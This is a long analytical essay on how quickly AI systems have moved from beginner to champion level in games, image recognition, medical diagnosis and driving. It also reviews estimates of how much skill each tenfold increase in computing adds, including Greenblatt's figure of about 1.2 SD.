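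Harmful mutations may not explain all the variation. *Whence Human Talents Neurobiologically* (2025) points out that many people are brilliant in most fields and bad at one, often mathematics. A general fault, such as inefficient neurons, should impair everything to a similar degree. Mental abilities are strongly correlated, but the correlation is much weaker among people with exceptional talents. Faults in particular parts, as in the widget machines, fit this pattern better, though the essay expresses a lot of confusion about the question.

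Much of the gap may come from practice instead. *Two explanations for variation in human abilities* separates competence, what someone can do now, from the ability to learn. Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, has played for several hours a day since he was five, so we can learn little about their brains by comparing him with someone who hardly plays. The essay argues that people with the same background and motivation would learn new tasks at roughly equal rates. It offers little evidence, mostly that people read and follow lectures at similar speeds, and it acknowledges that some people seem unable to learn calculus however hard they try.

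If practice accounts for most of the range, the last step of Yudkowsky's argument, that AI will cross the range quickly because little engineering is needed, also becomes doubtful. A program that already learns well might need no further engineering to become a champion, but it would still need the practice. According to the essay, AlphaGo took a hundred million games to reach the level of the Go champion Lee Sedol, about 2,000 times the roughly 50,000 he had played. Playing that many games could take days or decades, depending on how fast the program can play and how many computers its owners can afford.

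### Mice, chimpanzees and Einstein

In Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, Alexander says he found Yudkowsky's argument convincing until he read AI Impacts' timings for games, in which machines took decades to go from mediocre to world-class play. He tries to reconcile the two. He thinks harmful mutations leave too much unexplained, because the average person still seems immeasurably further above a mouse than below Einstein. That makes it hard to explain why machines took so long to get from the average person's level to the champion's.

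People may play chess on hardware made for something else. Alexander imagines a girl whose parents have locked her powerful gaming computer so that it runs only *Minecraft*, a game in which players build things out of blocks. She needs a calculator, so she builds one in the game, and it is extremely slow. The brain solves hard problems in milliseconds when a person catches a ball, but most people can't multiply two two-digit numbers in their heads. Poor chess players may be using something like the calculator made of blocks, while masters may have found a way to use more of the underlying hardware. Yudkowsky had made a similar point in 2008, when he compared using a human brain for physics to building the fastest car ever made of Jello, since brains evolved for hunting deer and arguing over the meat.

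This explanation predicts that AI will cross the human range slowly in chess or mathematics and quickly in tasks the brain evolved for. Alexander thought self-driving cars counted against it. Driving relies on recognising objects and moving around them, yet the cars had seemed stuck for some time between the worst human drivers and the best.

A system might also be far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, as the cars were. They had faster reflexes than any driver and never got lost, but coped badly with ice or with animals on the road. Their average performance fell within the human range, although hardly any single ability did. If this is typical, a long plateau may be the time it takes to fix a system's worst weakness, and performance could rise sharply once that is done. Alexander was still surprised that the average fell within the human range so often.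 One of his readers answered that we only compare people with computers at tasks where both have a chance, which excludes tasks like compiling spreadsheets.

Alexander favors the explanation that humans are so far beyond other animals that even the variation among humans is enormous. A mouse scores 10 on an invented "zoological IQ" scale, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, the average person 100 and Einstein 200. An AI project that started at zero and gained four points a year would reach the chimpanzee after 5 years, the village idiot after 12.5, the average person after 25 and Einstein after 50. It would spend three-quarters of those 50 years in the human range, between the village idiot and Einstein.

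He cites brain size as support. In a sample of 46 men, brain volumes ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, and a chimpanzee's is 275 to 500, so the largest human brain exceeds the smallest by nearly as much as the smallest exceeds a large chimpanzee's. Brain volume is a poor measure of intelligence, as he acknowledges. He also compares animals by encephalisation quotient, which relates brain size to body size and is 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans. The step from chimpanzee to human is larger than the step from mouse to chimpanzee if we subtract the quotients (5 against 2) but smaller if we divide them (a factor of 3 against 5), so the comparison again depends on the choice of scale.

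If Alexander is right, steady progress would take a long time to get through the human range. But the plateau could be very short if developers can simply scale up. Evolution produced the difference between chimpanzees and humans quickly, which suggests to him that intelligence is easy to increase once the basic design exists. He compares it to the hydrogen bomb, which was very hard to invent but is easy to enlarge by adding hydrogen. He also noted, however, that each improvement to chess engines and self-driving cars had taken a lot of work.

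*How Smart Are Humans?* disputes that humans are far more intelligent than other animals. Language lets people pass complex ideas from one generation to the next, which might have put them far ahead even if they were only one and a half times as intelligent as other primates. Going to space requires language, and nobody knows what orangutans would have achieved with it. If language was a single step that AI can't repeat, our lead over the apes is no evidence that adding more of the same ingredients makes a mind much more intelligent. One commenter replied that AI could share knowledge far better than people do, since developers can copy a system. That would help a group of AI systems advance, but it doesn't show how much scaling would improve a single system.

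### Small differences near the top

Like Wechsler's view of genius, *Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable* argues that around Einstein's level, a small gain in intelligence can bring a large gain in achievement. In 1905 Einstein published special relativity and explained light quanta and Brownian motion while working full-time at a patent office. His brain presumably differed little from other physicists', and he had not had three times as much training. An AI near that level might likewise achieve far more after a small adjustment, and forecasts based on computing power would miss that jump.

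A strong objection in the comments is that only the first person to reach a discovery gets credit for it, so someone slightly ahead of everyone else gets credit for a great many. A sprinter who always wins by a hundredth of a second has all the gold medals but is hardly faster than the runner-up. Einstein's record is therefore weak evidence of how steeply absolute ability rises near the top. Another commenter thought that evolution had never tuned human brains for abstract physics and that Einstein's happened to be well tuned for it. AI developers already tune their systems for abstract reasoning, so small adjustments are unlikely to produce a similar jump.

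Even if the essay is right, it doesn't show that AI would get quickly from ordinary ability to Einstein's. An AI could take ten years to get there and then, with one more small improvement, start solving problems no one had been able to solve. The change would look sudden to people who watch only for new discoveries.

### More than one scale

All these comparisons rank minds on a single scale. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel argue that no such scale exists outside our theories. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments. Because there is no principled way to weigh the great many possible goals and environments against one another, one formula might give a system an intelligence of 3.56 while another, about as plausible, gives a very different figure.

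Suppose a program drafts contracts 3 SD better than the average lawyer and negotiates 2 SD worse. If both tasks count equally, the program scores half an SD above the average lawyer overall. If negotiation counts three times as much as drafting, it scores three-quarters of an SD below. Under either weighting, its developers could raise its overall score above that of the best living lawyer by improving only its drafting, while it still negotiated 2 SD worse than the average lawyer.

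The objection undermines Yudkowsky's diagram and Alexander's zoological IQ equally, since both depend on a single axis of intelligence. It is much weaker against measurements of one well-defined task, such as chess, where people can agree on who won without agreeing on what intelligence is.

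## How many years machines took from beginner to champion

People have matched machines against human players for some seventy years, so for a few tasks we can date both the first program at beginner level and the first to beat the champion. Most of these timings come from AI Impacts. Its index, *Range of human performance*, lists only five, and a separate page covers ImageNet, a contest in which programs name the object in a photograph. *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’* (Grace, 2015) adds a rough figure for backgammon, and *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, a later project prompted by AI Impacts' question, adds one for poker.

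| Task | Start | End | Years | How the programs worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Above the best human, 2006 | about 49 | Search with a hand-written evaluation |
| English draughts | Beginner, about 1956 | Close to the champion, 1994 | about 38 | Search with a largely hand-written evaluation |
| Go | Beginner, before 1987 | Above the best human, 2017 | over 30 | Hand-written rules and search, then imitation followed by self-play, then self-play alone |
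| StarCraft | Beginner, 1998 | High professional, 2018 | about 21 | Hand-written scripts, then imitation followed by self-play |
| ImageNet | Untrained person, 2012 | Trained person, 2015 | 3 | Supervised labels |
| Diabetic retinopathy | Just below expert, 1996 | Expert, 2016 | 10 or 20 | Supervised labels, at least by the end |
| Poker (limit hold'em) | Better than average, 1997 | Unbeatable, 2015 | 18 | Hand-written rules, then self-play |
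| Backgammon | Beginner, undated | Champion level, undated | about 20 | Hand-written rules, then self-play |

### Where the dates come from

The chess figure of 49 years comes from two ratings. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) rates Alex Bernstein's 1957 program, apparently the first that could play a complete game, at about 800, a beginner's level. That number comes from a graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who doesn't appear to give a source. The program Rybka reached 2902 in 2006, above Magnus Carlsen's record of 2882 from 2014. IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue had already beaten the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but winning one match doesn't prove that it was the stronger player. If we count that match, the crossing took 40 years.

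The choice of starting level matters more. An average player has a rating of about 1500, not 800. According to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, a 2021 post on the forum LessWrong, the best home machine of 1984 had a rating of 1631, and home computers surpassed the best humans by 2005. So home computers took about 21 years to go from roughly average to champion.

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* counts from 1956, when Arthur Samuel of IBM showed his program on television. It is unclear how well the program played then, but in 1962 it beat a man who won the Connecticut championship four years later. The count ends in 1994, when the champion, Marion Tinsley, drew six games with the program Chinook and then withdrew because he had pancreatic cancer, never having lost a match to it.

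The starting date for Go is an informed guess, because early programs seldom played people in tournaments and so had no ratings. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) relies on estimates by a Go programmer and a Go wiki, which put programs above beginner level by 1987. The end date is more certain. AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, in May 2017. In October, DeepMind presented a version that had learned purely by self-play and beat the May version in 89 games out of 100, a lead of about 360 Elo points. The new version would therefore have been stronger than Ke Jie even if he could have won nearly nine games in ten against the old one.

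Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, estimates that programs took about 21 years to go from beginner to champion at StarCraft, a video game in which players command armies in real time. The count starts with the game's release in 1998, based on private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs, who thought a program could have beaten a novice from the outset. It ends in December 2018, when DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a strong professional 5–0, though at StarCraft II, the successor to the 1998 game. Many observers complained that AlphaStar won because it controlled its army faster and more accurately than any human can, and Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, thinks they were mostly right. DeepMind then limited a later version to 22 actions in five seconds. Gamepressure's *AI Among Top StarCraft 2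 Players* reports that this version still outperformed 99.8 per cent of players, which puts it near the top of the human range but not clearly above it.

The human benchmarks for ImageNet come from very few people. In AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), five untrained people had a median error rate of 19 per cent with five guesses per picture. The trained benchmark comes from one annotator, who had learned many of the categories and had an error rate of 5.1 per cent. The network AlexNet beat the untrained median in 2012 with 15.3 per cent, and a Microsoft network beat the annotator in 2015 with 4.5 per cent. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* treats the annotator's score as average, so it dates the first superhuman program to 2017.

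Doctors diagnose diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the back of the eye. Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* says the crossing took about ten years, but dates its start to 1996 and its end to late 2016. Even 20 years would cover only a small part of the human range, because the first program was already close to the specialists. It detected 88 per cent of diseased cases and correctly cleared 84 per cent of healthy ones, while specialists averaged 82 and 95 per cent. Google's 2016 program scored 97.5 and 93.4 per cent. But in a comparison of seven algorithms on more than 300,000 images, described in *Retinal Physician*, the algorithms detected between 51 and 86 per cent of diseased cases, and most did no better than human graders.

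### Which programs learned without imitation

The two longest climbs from beginner to champion, in chess and checkers, involved programs that hardly learned. Chess programs up to 2006 looked several moves ahead and judged the resulting positions with a formula, such as a count of the pieces, that programmers had written and tuned. They didn't imitate anyone, but they improved only when somebody rewrote them or bought a faster computer. Chinook, the checkers program, worked in much the same way. The 49 years for chess and 38 for checkers therefore measure how fast people built better programs and computers, not how fast a learning system passes through the human range.

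Learning from supervised labels is a form of imitation, because people supply the right answers and the program learns to give the same ones. Like chess programs that imitate people, such programs can still outperform individuals by averaging out their errors. In retinopathy, the standard for correct answers is the pooled judgement of several experts, and Johnson grades each specialist against it too.

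AlphaStar first learned by imitating human games and then played against versions of itself. Kotaku Australia reports that it reached StarCraft's Grandmaster rank in just over six weeks. StarCraft had existed for nearly 21 years when AlphaStar's training began.

Backgammon is a cleaner case because TD-Gammon, which Gerald Tesauro of IBM wrote in the early 1990s, learned by playing itself. It began with random play and learned to estimate its chance of winning from any position. Within a few years it played about as well as the best humans, though the stronger versions also used features of the position that Tesauro had designed by hand. Grace's figure of two decades covers all backgammon programs, and TD-Gammon accounts for only the last few years.

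The later poker programs also learned without human games to copy. In Texas hold'em players can't see one another's cards, and the limit version fixes the size of bets. Loki, a program from the University of Alberta, played better than average in 1997 by counting how many possible hands would beat its own. Polaris, from the same university, used counterfactual regret minimisation in 2007. In this method, the program plays against itself and adds up its *regret* for each action, which is how much better it would have done by taking that action than by playing as it did. In the basic version, it then chooses among the actions with positive regret in proportion to their totals. If the total is 30 for raising, 10 for calling and negative for folding, it raises three times in four, calls once in four and never folds.

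Polaris lost narrowly to two professionals but beat a team of six. In 2015 Alberta's Cepheus applied a faster form of the method to the whole game instead of a simplified version and became practically unbeatable, eight years after this kind of learning had reached professional level. In no-limit hold'em, where players choose how much to bet, professionals won more chips than Carnegie Mellon's Claudico in 2015, but the result was a statistical tie. Its successor, Libratus, beat four professionals by a wide margin in 2017. Those two years covered only the top of the human range, and the developers improved the method during that time.

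AlphaZero and the self-play version of AlphaGo would be the cleanest cases, but they appeared only after other programs had beaten the champions. Each passed through the range of human ability within days during training, too quickly to measure in a history counted in years. That leaves backgammon and two forms of poker, all games with a clear score. In these, the strongest program was one that did not learn by imitation, at a time when the best humans could still beat it.

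### What filled the years in chess

Chess has the best records. In round numbers, programs improved from a rating of 1300 to 2800 in 40 years, an average of 37.5 points a year. If computers doubled in speed every two years and this accounted for all of the improvement, each doubling added 75 points.

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, traced programs from 1957 to 2019 and found nearly the same rates. Programs gained 37.6 points a year, and a tenfold increase in computing went with a gain of 242 points, or 73 per doubling. Computing accounted for 88 per cent of the variation in strength. But the code improved over the same years as the computers, so part of the gain attributed to computing came from better programming.

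Estimates of the gain from faster hardware alone are lower. Grace puts it at 30 to 60 points per doubling, and Deep Blue's designers estimated 200 points per tenfold increase, or 60 per doubling. By these estimates, better programs account for the other 15 to 45 of the 75 points.

*A closer look at chess scalings*, by the LessWrong contributor Hippke, separates the effect of better programs from that of faster hardware by running a modern program, Stockfish 8 (2016), with only as much computation as an old machine could have supplied. The first version of the experiment, *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), found that Stockfish 8 would have reached Kasparov's level on a home computer from 1994. Better data on old processors moved the date to 1997. With the programs people actually had, home computers reached that level in about 2006, so better programs were worth roughly ten years.

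The gain per doubling was also uneven in these experiments. Halving Stockfish 8's computation lowered its rating by 14 points near the top and by 335 at the lowest setting. The program needed only 16 times as much computation to go from about 1900, a strong club player's rating, to 2800, but another 256 times as much to go from there to 3300. Another program, Houdini 3, needed about a 32-fold increase for the first of these steps. If Stockfish 8 had existed early enough, computers that doubled in speed every two years would have taken it from club player to champion in eight years. At 37.5 points a year, gaining those 900 points took 24 years. On this reckoning, two-thirds of that time was spent finding out how to write such a program.

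In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), Christiano suggested that some improvements to a program help on any machine but others help only on a big one, and he offered prizes for experiments to distinguish them. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Hippke tested the 2013 version of Stockfish against a 2021 version in fast games. The old version needed 32 times as much computation to match the new one, while good home processors had become only 8 times as fast. The faster processors closed between 30 and 50 per cent of the gap, depending on which ratings one uses, and better programs account for the rest.

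The share also depends on the level of play. One estimate from Hippke's data is that a modern program could have won the 1995 computer championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's computation, whereas hardware had improved more than a thousandfold since then. Hardware therefore mattered more for reaching the 1995 level. But nobody could realistically reach today's level by running the 1995 program on a bigger machine, so better programs mattered more at that level.

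Chess programs didn't improve more slowly as they approached the champion's level. By AI Impacts' figures, they gained about 43 rating points a year over the 49 years to 2006 and about 47 a year from then until July 2020, when the best program was rated 3558. Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, also describes chess ratings as rising in almost a straight line for more than 30 years. Chess is therefore no evidence that the human level is a special obstacle. Programs took decades to get from a beginner's rating of 800 to a champion's 2900 because that gap is large compared with what developers could add in a year.

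### Small teams, selected games and sudden jumps

For much of these histories, few people worked on the problem. Christopher Strachey wrote the first draughts program in his spare time. The regular StarCraft contests for programs began only in 2010, twelve years into the 21 or so that Korzekwa counts. We can't convert the years into person-years with any confidence, and Christiano offered money for a plausible estimate of the total effort put into chess programs. A thousand researchers might have made the same progress much faster, although they couldn't have made computers improve a hundred times as fast.

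The dates also depend on when people held contests. The chess master David Levy said that until 1977 there seemed to be no point in playing a formal challenge match, because no program was good enough. Poker programs played almost exclusively against professionals and other programs, so the date when they became "better than average" is vague. Because contests tend to begin once machines have a chance, we know much more about when machines reached the top of the human range than about when they entered it.

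The choice of games probably makes the crossings look long. A commenter on Christiano's post argued that chess has such a long record partly because progress was slow and steady. If a program had mastered chess in 1965, nobody would have decades of ratings to plot. The commenter also cited problems where a single paper had taken computers from complete failure to easy success. Under Grace's article, another commenter suggested that people may choose competitive games in which players can improve a lot with training. Noughts and crosses, for example, has no world championship because players soon run out of things to learn. Games that attract lifelong players will have a wide range of human ability, which may not be true of every job.

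An average rate of progress can also hide a sudden jump. In 1997 one of the best Go programs needed an 11-stone handicap to beat an 11-year-old, and as late as September 2015 no program had beaten a professional on equal terms. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol by four games to one. Machines spent nearly all of Go's 30 years at amateur level, then went from professional to champion in well under two years. Extending the earlier trend would have predicted a much longer wait.

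Neural networks made the difference in Go, and a commenter on Christiano's post attributed their success largely to hardware. The commenter said that the underlying ideas were fairly old but the networks became practical only on new machines. Thompson and colleagues estimate that AlphaGo used roughly 7,500 times as much computing power against Lee Sedol as Deep Blue had used against Kasparov. Yet the old Go programs couldn't have made good use of that much power. According to the same commenter, the modern program KataGo plays as well as a strong amateur on a single processor core without looking ahead, which the old programs couldn't do on large clusters.

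The jump on ImageNet was smaller. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* reports that every team mislabelled at least a quarter of the images in 2010 and 2011, and that AlexNet mislabelled about 16 per cent in 2012. That improvement took machines past the untrained humans, but AlexNet's method needed three more years to pass the trained human.

### Driving

Outside games, driving is the best-documented case. In 2015 Grace thought that automatic driving was gradually moving through the human range, and Alexander was later puzzled that the cars seemed to be making no progress there. In some cities they are now much safer than the average driver. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven about 271 million miles with nobody at the wheel by June 2026. Over that distance its cars had about three crashes with serious or fatal injuries, whoever was at fault,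 while average human drivers would have had 58, so Waymo had 95 per cent fewer. It also had 82 per cent fewer crashes in which an airbag opened.

These figures compare Waymo with an average that includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so they don't show that it is safer than the best humans. Quartz (2026) reports that the underlying research has passed peer review, but that the cars drive only on city roads mapped in advance. On those roads, the cars took about a decade to go from somewhere within the human range to well above the human average, with far more funding than any chess program had. They are also an imperfect example of AI that does not learn by imitation, since robotaxi companies learn partly from records of human driving.

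Training simulated drivers without such records takes much less time. The self-play system GigaFlow covered 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving in ten days, according to *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026). In the paper's own experiments, drivers trained by self-play with a simple reward almost never hit copies of themselves. But they did worse among cars that followed a different driving model, and longer training didn't close the gap.

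*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes similar trouble with drivers that learned on a simulated map of Tartu, Estonia. They got through intersections without collisions and nearly always turned from the correct lane, but they ignored stop signs and relied too much on other cars to cooperate. The developers have not yet tested them in real traffic.

An AI driver needs to know what people on the road expect, which it can't learn by playing against copies of itself. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) added 30 minutes of recorded human driving to self-play. Training took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card, and the resulting drivers could coordinate with recorded human traffic they had not seen before. A method that learns mainly by self-play may therefore need only a little human data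 to fit in with people, though nobody has yet shown that this is enough on a real street.

### A new method on today's computers

Chess programs took so long to improve largely because programmers had to wait for faster computers, and the developers of a new method might not have to. At 75 points per doubling of computation, going from 1300 to 2800 takes 20 doublings, or about a million times as much computation. Computers took 40 years to improve that much. A laboratory whose method first worked on one graphics card could rent 100,000 of them, which is nearly 17 doublings at once. If the extra cards helped as much as faster computers did in chess, the method would gain about 1,250 of the 1,500 points as soon as the laboratory could build and run the larger system.

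But if the first useful version already fills the largest data centre, as Greenblatt expects, most of the 20 doublings would have to come from better algorithms. Stockfish's programmers achieved the equivalent of five doublings in eight years. At that rate, 20 would take 32 years. At the rate Epoch AI estimated for language models, one doubling every eight months, 20 would take about 13 years. So for a method that improved like a chess program, the 20 doublings could take months if Byrnes is right about the size of the first useful version, but more than a decade if Greenblatt is.

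A brain-like method might also gain more from each doubling. Grace very roughly calculates, from the weak correlation between brain size and intelligence, that doubling the size of a human brain would add about 300 Elo points. Gaining 1,500 points would then take five doublings, or a little over three years at the rate for language models, even if the laboratory could add no more computers. Grace calls each step of this calculation problematic, and the result also depends on the correlation reflecting what extra brain tissue does.

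In Go, StarCraft and poker, the last part of the progress from beginner to champion took months to a few years once somebody had a learning method that suited the game and enough computing power to run it. These games are the best precedent for a new method on a single task with a clear score, but a poor one for running a company, where a lack of realistic practice could hold a system back much longer than it has held back simulated drivers.

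## How much computing it takes to move up the human range

The long histories of game programs combine the effects of better code and faster computers, and include years when hardly anybody was working on the game. Within a single training run, the method stays much the same while the computation grows, so it is easier to see how much a program improves with each tenfold increase.

### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

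The best-known run of this kind is DeepMind's 2017 training of AlphaGo Zero, the version of AlphaGo that learned Go purely by self-play. Like AlphaZero, it trained its network towards the moves selected by its search, which were usually better than the network's own first choice. Silver and Hassabis (2017) explain in *AlphaGo Zero* that the improved network goes back into the search, the next games are slightly better, and the cycle repeats over millions of games.

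The program began with random moves, and its rating kept rising after it matched the best humans. It played 4.9 million games in three days and could beat its predecessor after 36 hours, according to Discover's *The AI That Dominated Humans in Go Is Already Obsolete*. The post *Alpha Go Zero comments* gives 48 hours as the time it took to pass the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. After three days it beat that version 100 games to 0. A larger network that trained for 40 days reached an Elo rating of 5185, compared with 3739 for the Lee Sedol version, according to the review *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017).

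DeepMind also trained an identical network on games by human professionals. Self-play caught up with it within 24 hours on the same computing resources. *Alpha Go Zero comments* reports an earlier expectation that learning from scratch would take three months to years if learning from human games took about a month. Because the network and the amount of computing were the same, the comparison is good evidence that the human-trained system was limited by its examples. It is weaker evidence about how much computing self-play needs, since a day of training can use a lot of chips.

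The amount of computing is clearer for AlphaZero, the more general successor, which used the same settings for three games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) reports that it overtook the chess program Stockfish after four hours, the shogi program Elmo in under two, and the Lee Sedol version of AlphaGo after eight. Stockfish was already far stronger than any human, so AlphaZero must have crossed the whole human range in chess in less than four hours. But it used 5,000 of Google's AI chips to generate its games. Four hours on 5,000 chips is 20,000 chip-hours, or more than two years on one chip. With a hundredth of the chips, the same training would have taken more than two weeks.

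DeepMind also had to train a separate network for each game. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well, so AlphaZero started from random play three times.

### Greenblatt's reading of one curve

In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (2025), Greenblatt used AlphaGo Zero's curve to estimate how many SDs of skill a program gains from a tenfold increase in effective compute. Reading the chart by eye, he put one version at about 2400 Elo after 15 hours, roughly the level of the thousandth-best human, and at about 4000 after 40 hours, somewhat above the best. If the machines worked at a steady pace, total computation grew by a factor of 40/15, or a bit less than three. He valued the gain at perhaps 1.9 SD, which gives

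1.9 / log₁₀(40/15) ≈ 4.5 SD per factor of ten.

Rounding the increase in computation up to threefold gives 4.0, and Greenblatt settles on "closer to 4".

The 1.9 SD estimate is based on there being 100,000 to a million Go players. Among 100,000 players, the thousandth-best is about 2.3 SD above the median and the best about 4.3, a gap of about 1.9. Among a million, the gap is 1.7. If we count only 2,000 professionals, the thousandth-best is the median player and the best is 3.3 SD higher. The same 25 hours of training would then correspond to a gain of 7.7 SD per tenfold increase in computing.

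Greenblatt thinks even 4 is too high, partly because both points come from the same run. Towards the end of a run, developers usually lower the *learning rate*, which controls how much each training step changes the network, and performance often improves when they do. The network at hour 15 hasn't had this benefit, so it is weaker than the best network DeepMind could have trained in 15 hours, which exaggerates the progress from hour 15 to hour 40.

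The best network size also depends on how much computation is available, because a large network needs a lot of it before it plays well, while a small one improves quickly and then levels off. Greenblatt notes that the larger AlphaGo Zero network seems to have used more computation to reach Elo ratings of both 2400 and 4000. Developers can save some computation by starting with a small network. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes how KataGo moved through four network sizes in 19 days, switching whenever the next one had caught up.

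Greenblatt's other reason is that actual progress around human level was slower than 4 SD per factor of ten would imply. He guesses that the original AlphaGo, which started with imitation, took substantially more computation to pass through the human range, but he calls the evidence circumstantial and asks readers whether they can confirm it. He estimates 2 to 4 SD per factor of ten for AlphaGo Zero, and thinks it might be closer to 1 if the program could not search while playing.

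### Comparing many runs

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones made the comparison that Greenblatt lacked. He used AlphaZero's method to train about 200 networks on Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. He varied the board size from 3×3 to 9×9, the network size and the length of training, and saved 2,800 snapshots of the networks as they trained. Then he had the snapshots play one another.

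In each run, strength followed an S-shaped curve from random play to a level where the network stopped improving. Jones took the strongest snapshot from any run at each amount of computation and fitted a line to these snapshots. A single run rises steeply towards this line, touches it, and then falls below it as its network becomes too small for the amount of computation. The slope of a single run can therefore overstate or understate how much strength more computation adds, depending on which part of the run we look at.

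Playing strength rose by about 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase in computation, so a program with twice its opponent's computation won roughly two games in three. Progress was smooth all the way to perfect play. Jones rated the networks against a perfect player instead of humans, so we can't tell where human level falls in that range. But if progress generally stalled at human level, there should have been a flat stretch somewhere.

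AlphaGo Zero gained 1,600 Elo points between hours 15 and 40, or about 3,750 per factor of ten in computing, which is more than seven times Jones's slope. Some of the difference is due to the games, because there is much less to learn in 9×9 Hex than in Go, and Elo points in different games are not interchangeable. If we ignore that and count 1,600 points as 1.9 SD in Hex, as we did in Go, Jones's slope is only 0.6 SD per factor of ten. This is far too crude to use as an estimate, but it makes 4 SD look high.

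Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found a still gentler slope in two other games, Connect Four and Pentago. They express playing strength as a power of training computation,

γ ∝ *C*^α, with Elo = 400 log₁₀ γ,

so a tenfold increase in *C* adds 400α points. In both games α was 0.55, or 220 points per factor of ten. Jones's data correspond to an α of about 1.3, and Neumann and Gros could not explain the difference, though they suggest the type of game or the shape of the networks. A follow-up, *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), reports that strength follows power laws at least partially in Oware and checkers too. In Connect Four and Pentago, the gains continued at the same rate until the programs were close to perfect play.

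One of their results counts against Greenblatt's correction. They found that the best network size grows roughly as *C*^0.62, and that DeepMind's networks were far smaller than this trend implies they should have been. If the trend extends to Go, AlphaGo Zero was already falling behind what networks of the best size could achieve with the same computation, and its slope would understate the gain from computation. But the trend comes from tiny networks on simple games. DeepMind's own larger network was apparently slower to reach 2400 and 4000, which is more direct evidence and supports Greenblatt's correction.

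More computation can strengthen a player during play as well as in training. Jones found that ten times as much training could replace about 15 times as much search during play, until hardly any search was left. A laboratory that can't afford a longer training run can therefore still get a stronger player for an important match by letting it search longer.

### How Greenblatt gets to 1.2

Greenblatt estimates that AI systems that already match top human professionals improve by about 1.2 standard deviations (SD) for each tenfold increase in effective compute. He describes his view as "maybe a bit above 1 SD with huge error bars".

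Greenblatt relies mostly on language models. GPT-4 beat its predecessor GPT-3.5 by 0.5 standard deviations (SD) on the SAT, a college admission test, by 1.2 SD on the law school admission test, and by 1.9 SD on an advanced calculus exam. Greenblatt thinks GPT-4 had 10 to 30 times as much effective compute, which suggests a gain of around 1 SD per factor of ten. These two models learned mainly by imitation. His other comparison is more relevant to the question because OpenAI's o1-preview, o1 and o3 used increasing amounts of reinforcement learning. Each was about 1 SD better than the one before on both Codeforces, a site for programming contests, and the AIME, a mathematics contest for strong American school students. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times as much computation as o1, and Greenblatt thinks a similar increase from o1-preview to o1 is plausible.

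Data on human brain size give Greenblatt a reason to estimate more than 1 SD. An increase of 1 SD in brain size, about 12 per cent in volume, is associated with an increase of about 0.3 SD in IQ. Multiplying by 1.12 twenty times gives a factor of nearly ten, so a brain ten times as large would gain 20 × 0.3 = 6 SD. If training computation grows with both the size of the network and the amount of data, a tenfold increase in computation makes the network only about three times as large, and the gain falls to 3 SD. Greenblatt gives this argument little weight, partly because the genes and ageing processes that shrink a brain may also impair it in other ways.

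In his scenario, the tenfold increase that adds 1.2 SD also provides three times as many copies of the system, each running 1.25 times as fast. A developer who cared only about making one system cleverer could presumably gain more than 1.2 SD from the same increase.

One commenter objected that Greenblatt's comparison of the OpenAI models counted only the computation used for reinforcement learning and ignored the much larger amount used earlier to train on text. If, for example, the earlier training took 100 units for each model and the reinforcement learning took 1, 10 and 100, the totals would be 101, 110 and 200. Total computation would then have only about doubled from o1-preview to o3 while performance rose by 2 SD, which is a far higher return than 1 SD per factor of ten.

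Someone replying in the same discussion granted that the estimate might be somewhat low, but argued that most of the improvement came from adding reinforcement learning, because o1 had received much less of it than was ideal for these tasks. For forecasts, the arithmetic supports this reply. The next tenfold increase in reinforcement learning would raise total computation from 200 to 1,100, or 5.5 times, and the one after that would raise it from 1,100 to 10,100, or more than nine times. Developers can get a large improvement from a small increase in total computation only while reinforcement learning is a small part of it. After that, the improvement from each tenfold increase in total computation approaches the improvement from a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning alone.

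### From standard deviations to years

On the scale that Greenblatt used for Go, a skilled player is 2 SD above the median, the best human 4.5, and a strongly superhuman program 7.5. To get from skilled to strongly superhuman, a program has to gain 5.5 SD. If it gains *r* SD per factor of ten and effective compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, a gain of *D* takes

*D* / (*r* log₁₀ *g*) years.

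Greenblatt puts current growth at about 15-fold a year, which could come from five times as much computing and algorithms that are three times as efficient. The table also includes threefold growth, which better algorithms alone would provide if the supply of computing stopped growing. Its third rate, a millionfold, is Greenblatt's median guess for the first year after AI systems have taken over AI research within a company.

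| SD per factor of ten | Effective compute needed for 5.5 SD | Time at 3-fold a year | Time at 15-fold a year | Time at a millionfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 times | 2.9 years | 1.2 years | 3 months |
| 2 | 560 times | 5.8 years | 2.3 years | 5.5 months |
| 1.2 | 38,000 times | 9.6 years | 3.9 years | 9 months |

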